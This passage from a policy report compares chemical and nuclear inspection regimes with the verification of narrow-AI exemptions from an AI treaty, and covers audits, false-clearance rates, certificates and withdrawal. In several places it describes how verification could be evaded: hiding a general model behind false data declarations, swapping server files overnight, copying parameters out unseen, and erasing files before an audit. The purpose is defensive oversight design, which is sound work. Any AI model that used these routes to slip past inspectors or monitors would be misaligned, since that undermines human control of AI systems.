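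Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that, like the audit findings of Brundage and colleagues, would lapse when the tools or the operating environment changed. A minor update could go through a faster review. *Soei* (2026) proposes a way to supervise AI agents that write software. It would automatically reduce an agent's permitted autonomy if repeated tests or evidence from live use showed worse results, for example after a model upgrade. Such tests would catch the hospital's update only if they ran on the live records system or an exact copy of it.

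An exemption should list incoming connections as well as outgoing ones, including who may send the system requests and what happens to its answers. The inspectors' network monitor could report any new connection as soon as it appeared. The monitor would not detect someone copying results to an outside agent by hand, so the applicant would also need to record who set each project and why.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the combined system. Where agents work across several organisations, the Singapore Consensus assigns oversight of the whole chain to whoever operates the orchestration layer. In the enzyme example, that might be the company with the general agent. That company never applied for an exemption, and the inspectors may never have heard of it. The laboratory's owner controls the accounts, so a regulator could reasonably forbid the owner to connect any outside agent without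 permission.

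## How chemical and nuclear inspectors verify permitted purposes

The same robots in an automated laboratory can make an enzyme or a toxin. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have dealt with this kind of dual use for decades. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but can also be used as a weapon, and enriched uranium can be used in a power station or a warhead. Governments wanted to keep the peaceful uses, so they wrote treaties that forbid the weapons, permit the materials for other purposes, and provide for inspections to verify compliance.

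### The purpose rule for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article II defines any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The definition names no specific substances. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity.

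An owner therefore has to pass two tests, one of intention and one of quantity. Intention is hard to prove, but an inspector can compare the size of a stockpile with what the stated use requires. A pesticide maker that kept a hundred times as much of an ingredient as its sales could require would have trouble justifying the stockpile.

The rule also covers unlisted poisons. In February 2026, five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's killers had used epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a painkiller. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any toxic chemical used to kill is legally a chemical weapon, whether natural or synthetic. By contrast, a ban on a list of AI training methods would not cover new methods.

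Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns something toxic, so the convention sorts some chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and similar substances. *Annexure on Chemicals*, as reproduced by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists having little or no permitted use as one criterion for Schedule 1. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The schedules determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. The ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that are on none of the schedules, such as chlorine.

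### One tonne for each country

Even Schedule 1 has an exemption, because doctors use a few of these chemicals and armies need them to test gas masks. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a country to use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year, and the checks depend on the amount.

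| Place of production | Limit | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research or medical laboratory | Less than 100 g a year | No declaration or inspection |
| Approved research or medical facility | 10 kg a year | Declarations, regular inspection and monitoring instruments |
| One approved facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declarations, regular inspection and monitoring instruments |
| The country's single small-scale facility | The national limit of one tonne | Declarations, regular inspection and monitoring instruments |

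The single small-scale facility also has physical limits. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels above five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production line must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit. These limits are useful because an owner who wanted to make much larger amounts would have to install equipment that an inspector could see.

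The owner's government describes a new facility at least 180 days before the facility starts work and gives the same notice of any change. Every year the government reports what the facility made and used, and what the facility expects to make next. At the 10 kg facilities, inspectors check that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that nobody has diverted the declared ones, and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

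An exemption for narrow AI could use both a fixed limit and a test of need. The genome model might use less compute than the ceiling for biological models but far more than its stated task requires. An inspector would need to know how much compute comparable projects had used, just as a chemical inspector needs to know how much nerve agent it takes to test a gas mask.

### Routine visits and challenge inspections

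In 2025 OPCW inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries. They went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities and 10 Schedule 3 facilities. The other 130 visits were to plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026, but its Director-General warned in March that rising costs and poor security might prevent some of them. By November its members owed about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget. Sabrina Dallafior, who had become Director-General in July, asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported. An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable to the same shortfalls if the states it inspected also funded it.

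Routine visits cover declared sites, but Article IX of the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country to enter the site, and the host can cover equipment or lock computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

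No country has ever held a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, when a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people. Members did not request a challenge inspection even after that attack. They have instead agreed to special missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, usually with the host's consent.

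The OPCW says only that the drafters had a different political environment in mind. A likely reason is that an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and invites a challenge in return. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much. Readiness for these inspections is also declining. In May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country.

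### Chlorine in Sudan

The purpose of an ordinary chemical is hard to judge, as a current dispute over Sudan shows. The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The Washington Post published documents in September 2026 that bear on the dispute. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) says they point to chlorine shipments intended for civilian use, a possible stockpile, and sites for making and testing munitions. Sudan's government denies using chemical weapons.

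The chlorine would prove little, because waterworks need it too. Former inspectors who spoke to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026) paid more attention to the gas canisters. Gareth Williams, once a senior OPCW official, said the images showed canisters adapted as munitions, which would break the convention even if no one had used them. Article II treats devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals as a separate category of banned weapon, so an inspector can find a violation without establishing what the chlorine was for. Lennie Phillips, another former inspector, agreed that the evidence was consistent with a weapons programme but said there was too little information to tell whether the chlorine had been used.

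An inspector of narrow AI could look for similar evidence. A general-purpose model on a genome company's server might have an innocent explanation, but software that decodes the genome model's DNA output into English would be much harder to explain.

The OPCW cannot investigate on its own initiative. Some members have asked Sudan for clarification under a weaker part of Article IX, but on 24 November the Director-General said that nobody had yet given her staff any detailed information, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). Members also disagree about who should investigate. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked Sudan to complete a national inquiry. In July the United States had rejected Sudan's own committee as a substitute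 for independent inspection and demanded immediate access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). In late November there was still no sign that any state had requested a challenge inspection.

### Counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors rely much more on measurement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The agency's 1972 model agreement defines the aim as timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" from peaceful use.

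A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that someone might be able to make a bomb from, allowing for waste. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). Some physicists think these figures are too high, because a skilled designer could use less.

"Timely" depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The agency's traditional goal is to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

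To find a diversion, inspectors divide a plant into zones and balance the books for each one:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result should be zero, but measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kg. If they calculated the balance every month and the error stayed at 1% of the month's plutonium, they could detect a loss of about 22 kg, but that is still nearly three significant quantities. Accounting for computation on chips has the same difficulty.

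Inspectors therefore also rely on other checks. The owner gives the IAEA the plant's design, and inspectors compare the building with the drawings, looking for pipes or rooms that could let material bypass the measuring points. They return during the plant's life to look for changes. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record movements between visits. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

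### Nuclear material outside safeguards

The model agreement also lets some material escape these checks, and its clauses are the closest nuclear equivalent to an exemption for narrow AI.

The IAEA can exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards at a state's request. The limit for plutonium is 1 kg for the whole country, an eighth of the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity, and any exempted enriched uranium uses up part of the same allowance. If a state wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again.

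Both features would suit AI. The MIRI draft allows any number of training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and a national total would stop an applicant or a state from accumulating small runs without limit. Connecting an exempted model to a more general system could automatically end its exemption, just as mixing exempted plutonium with non-exempt material does.

Safeguards can end when material has been used up, or diluted so much that nobody could practicably recover it. This is a much stricter test than showing that the material is in a harmless form. A language model whose developer had suppressed its knowledge of biology would fail an equivalent test, because a little fine-tuning can restore the knowledge.

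Paragraph 14 of the model agreement is more troubling because it lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, most obviously as submarine fuel. The state promises not to make weapons from the material, tells the IAEA how much it is withdrawing and for roughly how long, and accepts safeguards again when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency cannot demand classified knowledge of the military activity. A submarine's reactor may contain enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and for years inspectors could have little more than the state's promise that it won't be used to make them.

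No state had used this clause when Australia announced its plan for nuclear-powered submarines in 2021. Australia and Brazil have since discussed arrangements with the IAEA. Critics worry mainly about the precedent, because a state that wanted a bomb could ask for the same terms. A military exemption for narrow AI would be even easier to abuse. An army that withdrew the genome model's chips from inspection for a year could train many other models on them and then return every chip in perfect condition.

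### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme at the same site, in buildings the inspectors had no reason to enter. Iraq was also building large plants elsewhere to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the war, when a United Nations resolution gave them far greater access.

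Iraq's declarations about its safeguarded material had been largely correct but very incomplete. The IAEA responded in 1992 by asking states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, states had often waited until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

The Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to the safeguards agreement, made larger changes. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, and other buildings at a site they are already inspecting with two hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because a few particles may show that somebody has enriched uranium there.

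For states that have not accepted the protocol, the IAEA concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. A certificate for the genome model should be limited in the same way. Checking the model's training run can support a statement about that run, but concluding that the applicant has no secret project requires evidence from outside the declared site.

Inspectors can have wide access and still have large gaps in what they know, as in Syria. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and by March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had found in the country's declarations. By then, a new government was helping inspectors. In May, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

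### Where AI fits the comparison

Most of the tools in these two regimes have an AI counterpart, but some work much less well on software.

| Chemical or nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity limits | Compute ceilings | The same computation produces a more capable model each year |
| Design verification | Reading the code and architecture | Nearly the same code can train a genome model or a language model, and engineers can change it in minutes |
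| Seals and cameras | Sealed racks, cameras and hashes of the parameters | A model can leave through a cable without breaking a seal |
| Challenge inspections | Surprise audits | The owner can erase files before the inspectors get in |
| Samples and swabs | Tests on the model and re-runs of its training | A chip keeps no trace of the program it ran last month |

The most fundamental problem is that a model can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken to a secret laboratory is missing from the store. If somebody copies the genome model's parameters, the original stays in place with the same hash, so no balance will show a loss. Inspectors therefore have to prevent the first copy from leaving, and the 80-gigabyte file could leave in about 11 minutes over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second.

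Physical material also leaves evidence of what people did with it. In 1992 IAEA analysts found that North Korea's plutonium came from several rounds of separation, although its government had declared only one. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 gas cylinders and learned that somebody had removed them a month earlier. They still took samples from the empty storage containers and found what may have been pieces of the cylinders in a scrapyard. Deleting a language model leaves no physical remains, and the chips that trained it look the same as any others. Inspectors can reconstruct what happened from logs, network records and saved checkpoints, but only if somebody outside the applicant's control kept them.

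Chemical samples also have limits as evidence of purpose. A swab can prove that a nerve agent was present, which nearly settles the question because nerve agents have almost no peaceful use. Finding chlorine would reveal very little about its purpose, since chlorine has many peaceful uses. General-purpose computation is closer to chlorine because its lawful uses vastly outnumber the forbidden ones.

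Finally, a server can change function faster than a factory. The OPCW still inspects some former weapons plants more than ten years after their owners converted them to peaceful production. Converting one back would take building work that inspectors might notice. Switching a server from the genome model to a language model only requires loading another file, and an owner could do it every night and switch back by morning. Annual visits would be nearly useless against this, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring or control over which files the server can load.

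### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Supporters of AI treaties reasonably reply that plutonium should be compared with specialised chips, not model parameters. Inspectors count fissile material because it is scarce and every bomb needs it, and specialised chips are the scarce input for AI. Model parameters are more like weapon blueprints, which are also easy to copy and which nobody counts to control the spread of nuclear weapons.

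In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Scher and colleagues add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes new chips easier to track, and that advanced training needs thousands of them. They also list challenge inspections as one way to find undeclared chips. These surprise visits should work better for finding chips than files, because an owner can't remove a thousand chips and their power supply as quickly as they can delete a file.

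This comparison is much better, but chips, unlike plutonium, can be diverted without being removed from their peaceful use for good. Someone could use them for a prohibited purpose over a weekend, and an inspector who counted them on Monday would find them all there. The diverted resource is computing time, so inspectors have to know what the chips did as well as where they are. Harack and colleagues describe making credible claims about computations as the central difficulty. They judge that states could not verify rules for data centres if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

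The nuclear idea of timely detection also carries over, with shorter deadlines. If 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models, served as a significant quantity, the time available to inspectors would depend on the size of the cluster. At 40% of full speed:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
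| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Monthly checks, like those inspectors make on separated plutonium, would be barely frequent enough for the genome model's 1,000 chips and far too infrequent for a large data centre. They would also miss modifications to an existing model, which take less computing than training a new one.

Control over chips is weakest once training has finished. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold and run the genome model. The MIRI draft lets people own up to 16 such chips without declaring them, enough to run eight stolen copies. A regime based on chips can make a forbidden model hard to train, but for a model of this size it also has to keep the trained parameters from leaking.

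## Granting, renewing and withdrawing an exemption

An inspection produces separate findings on the data, the chips, the system's restrictions, its test scores, its response to fine-tuning and its autonomy. A regulator should not average them. If the genome model had spotless data records but learned programming a hundred times faster than a new network, the records would not make up for that result. Deciding what to do when the evidence is incomplete is harder, and depends on who has to prove what.

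### The burden of proof

The MIRI draft puts the burden on the developer, since it presumes that unauthorised work above the compute limits aims at superintelligence. Ordinary product law often puts the burden on the regulator instead. Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary can ban a medical device only after finding that it involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. If a better label could solve the problem, the secretary must first give the manufacturer written notice and time to change the label.

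The main reason to put the burden of proof on the applicant is that it knows what it trained and the inspector doesn't. If the regulator had to prove that a model was general, a developer would benefit from keeping poor records. Another reason is that a mistaken clearance may be impossible to reverse.

No applicant can fully prove that a system is narrow, because the claim covers an unlimited number of tasks. A hostile regulator could always ask for one more test. Large companies could afford to keep testing, but a university genomics group probably could not.

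A reasonable compromise is to give the applicant a fixed list of things to prove. The applicant would have to open its data, code and chips to inspection and stay within ceilings that both sides agreed before testing. The regulator would then have to grant the exemption or give a specific reason for refusing, which the applicant could contest. The draft by Scher and colleagues already has a similar provision for smaller runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where its technical body may give exempted kinds of work a presumption of approval.

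An applicant that blocks the inspection should not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditing standards do, and that disputes go to arbitration.

### How many false clearances to expect

Suppose 5% of applicants are hiding a general system, and the checks miss 30% of those and wrongly fail 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 applicants, 50 are hiding something and 15 of them pass, along with about 903 of the 950 honest ones. In general, if b is the share of dishonest applicants, m the share of those that the checks miss and f the share of honest applicants that they wrongly fail, then

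false clearances as a share of all clearances = bm ÷ [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here that is 0.015 ÷ 0.9175, or about 1.6%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of b. If 20% of applicants were dishonest, 7.3% of clearances under the same checks would be false. A regulator with a reputation for weak checks would probably attract more dishonest applicants.

Whether a 1.6% chance of a hidden general system is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a false clearance does H times as much harm as an honest exemption does good, an exemption is worth granting only when that chance is below 1 ÷ (1 + H). If H is 50, the limit is about 2%, and these checks are good enough. If H is 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, and they are far too weak. A compute ceiling on exempted systems helps by limiting the harm from a mistake.

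The regulator could require every applicant to pass a second check with the same error rates as the first. The benefit depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. The table assumes that the checks wrongly fail honest applicants independently of each other.

| Checks | Hidden systems that pass, out of 50 | Honest systems refused, out of 950 | False clearances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
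| One check | 15 | 48 | 1.6% |
| Two checks that miss hidden systems independently | 4.5 | 93 | 0.5% |
| Two checks with some shared weaknesses | 10.6 | 93 | 1.2% |
| Two checks that miss exactly the same hidden systems | 15 | 93 | 1.7% |

In the last case, the second check makes the result slightly worse, because it removes only honest systems. This could happen if both checks relied on the same false declaration. For example, one inspector might sample the declared data while another searched it for English. Neither would find anything if the applicant had trained the model on a different dataset.

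The third row assumes that 20% of hidden systems pass every check of this kind, and that each check independently misses one in eight of the others. Ten such checks would still miss 20% of hidden systems and would refuse 40% of honest applicants. A better approach would combine data sampling with a fine-tuning test on parameters that inspectors copy directly from the applicant's server. The fine-tuning test could reveal general training even if the declaration was false.

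### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ largely in how much deception an audit could detect. The table includes their cost and readiness estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | What it could miss | Rough cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying the model | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
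| 2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, sample logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
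| 4 | Continuous, with several audit teams and unannounced visits | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the last two dates assume that significant investment starts soon. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they may have a commercial interest in more auditing. But the paper states openly that the cheaper levels would detect little.

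The highest level is meant to provide what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation, strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It would need tamper-evident logs across the company's computers and chips that could prove what they had run. Inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and a separate group would try to defeat the verification system. Several teams would reach their conclusions with "no shared dependencies", since independence makes a second check worthwhile.

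These levels apply to whole companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can correctly clear a company's best-behaved system but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The certificate should state a level of assurance for each finding, because the evidence that the genome model is narrow may be much stronger than the evidence that its owner has no secret project.

### Who inspects and who pays

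A domestic regulator could use its own staff or accredited private auditors. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve a monitored run, which protects against one government favouring its own companies. But each government would have a commercial reason to obstruct the other's companies. Even if both sides' inspectors were fair, and each side independently refused 5% of honest applicants by mistake, nearly 10% would be refused overall. Requiring written reasons tied to agreed criteria would at least make a political refusal easier to recognise.

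Private auditors have a different conflict of interest, because a company that pays for an audit may not hire a critical auditor again. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, and from the third level upwards it should come from someone other than the company. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

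Some of these rules will be hard to follow in a small field. Many of the experts hold shares in AI companies, and an auditor with only a few possible clients will depend heavily on each one. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. They also want an oversight body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

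The regulator could avoid much of the applicant's influence over the auditor by choosing the auditor and paying it from a common fund. The MIRI draft would fund its technical body through contributions from the members of its executive council, initially the United States and China. This removes the applicant's influence, but the inspectors could lose funding if members don't pay their contributions, a problem the OPCW has had.

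The cost of an audit also matters to honest applicants. At $4 per chip-hour, training the genome model would cost about $5.6 million, so a $1 million audit would add 18%. The distilled clinic assistant needs only about $8,000 of chip time, and an audit would cost at least 37 times as much. These audit estimates are for leading AI companies, and a narrow inspection might cost much less. The regulator should still subsidise small applicants, or the exemption will mainly benefit large companies.

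### How long a certificate should last

Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to keep audit findings current: a fixed expiry date and live certification. Under live certification, somebody maintains a current record of the conditions behind each finding, and a material change suspends or downgrades the certificate until a review. They suggest examining things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, and monitoring software settings continuously.

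An exemption needs both live certification, which can catch changes the applicant makes, and an expiry date, which forces inspectors to repeat the fine-tuning test with current methods.

The safety margin in the fine-tuning test gives a rough way to set that date:

years of margin = ln(compute used in the test ÷ compute the rule requires) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods)

If the rule requires a model to pass at 10^22 FLOP and it also passes at 10^23, it has a tenfold margin. That margin would last about 2.1 years if fine-tuning improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for language models. Fine-tuning methods may improve at a different rate, and a sudden advance could use up the margin in a day. A one-year certificate would leave some room for error.

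### Changes approved in advance

Developers update software far more often than once a year, and a full inspection for every update would be impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that use AI. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan is optional. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) and the guidance it replaced, the process works as follows:

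1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The manufacturer makes the approved changes by following the protocol, without applying again.

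A change outside the plan or a departure from the protocol still needs a new application, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. A plan can also cover devices that update automatically.

Two conditions that the U.S. Code sets for medical devices with planned changes would be useful for narrow AI. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a defective product approved by promising to improve it. And a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally cleared, without the later changes.

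The second condition prevents the model from gradually drifting away from what the regulator examined. Suppose the genome model's plan let each monthly update raise the model's score on outside tasks by one point over the previous version. After a year, the score could be 12 points higher even though no update had broken the rule. The plan should instead compare every update with the certified model and add up the compute used for all of them. If each update took 10^21 FLOP, ten would reach the 10^22 budget that inspectors had used in their fine-tuning test.

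The genome model's plan might allow newly published genomes from a named archive but exclude text and any data generated by another model. Inspectors would have to run the tests themselves, because an applicant hiding a general model would want its own tests to find nothing. A device manufacturer, by contrast, has good commercial reasons to find out when its product has stopped working.

### What should reopen a certificate

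The response to a change should depend on how much of the earlier evidence it undermines. These are possible rules for the genome model:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning outside the agreed plan | Every test of the parameters | Go back to the certified version until inspectors have tested the new one |
| A new tool or connection | The limits on autonomy | Disconnect it until inspectors have reviewed it |
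| A new base model | Nearly everything | Treat it as a new application |
| A better elicitation method | Earlier failures to bring out an ability | Let the model keep running, but repeat the tests within 60 days |
| Unexpected outputs, such as DNA that decodes into English | The declared training data | Pause the model and preserve the logs |
| A whistleblower's report | Whatever the report concerns | Visit without warning, and pause the model if the evidence supports the report |

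Some apparently minor changes that Brundage and colleagues warn about, such as a relaxed filter or a different routing rule, belong in the second row. They add that experts have not yet agreed how large a change should trigger recertification. A regulator could start with a long list of reportable changes and later remove those that never affected test results.

A better elicitation method would be the most disruptive trigger, because it would affect every certificate at once. Fine-tuning one copy of the genome model with 10^22 FLOP would cost about $28,000. Training two comparison networks for up to three times as long would bring the total to roughly $196,000, excluding inspectors' pay. Repeating the test for 200 exempted models of this size would cost about $39 million. The regulator would have to start with the largest models and the most widely accessible ones.

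A whistleblower's report should not suspend an exemption automatically, because a competitor could then shut down a rival with an anonymous letter. Applicants should be able to report their own mistakes without losing the exemption, provided they report them promptly and the mistakes can be fixed.

### Withdrawing an exemption

The mildest response is a pause. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could pause a single training run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. Inspectors who control a finished model's decryption key could pause it just as easily, but the consequences may be worse. A hospital that relied on the genome model for diagnoses would need a replacement or time to arrange one.

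The regulator could instead restrict the model by reducing the number of requests it accepts, removing a tool or moving it to inspected servers. This makes sense if the problem is autonomy or a weak filter. It would be a poor response to proof that the applicant had lied about the training data, because the applicant might have lied about other things too.

Withdrawing an exemption quickly may conflict with treating its holder fairly. The U.S. Code allows a proposed ban on a medical device to take effect immediately if the danger to health is unreasonable, direct and substantial. The government must then promptly notify those affected and give them a reasonable opportunity for an informal hearing. A regulator of narrow AI could likewise keep a suspect model paused while its owner responds to the evidence.

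Deleting the model is the most severe option and the hardest to verify. Destroying the encryption key would make every copy useless at once, but only if no unencrypted copy had ever been made, which inspectors can't prove. Inspectors should keep one sealed copy as evidence, or the applicant could use the deletion to hide what it had done. After the deletion, they would need to trace any models that other developers had trained on the deleted model's output.

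None of this works once a model's parameters are published, because nobody can take back the copies. A regulator could then only remove the model from official servers and forbid further training at declared sites.

Permission to publish should be a separate decision with a much higher standard of proof, because the regulator cannot let the exemption expire once the model is published. If training methods improve threefold each year, 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning in five years' time would be worth about 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP today, more than the genome model's entire original training. Inspectors could not promise that a published model would stay within a fixed capability ceiling for that long. Evidence that the model had almost no head start over a new network would stay valid for longer, since better training methods would usually help both.
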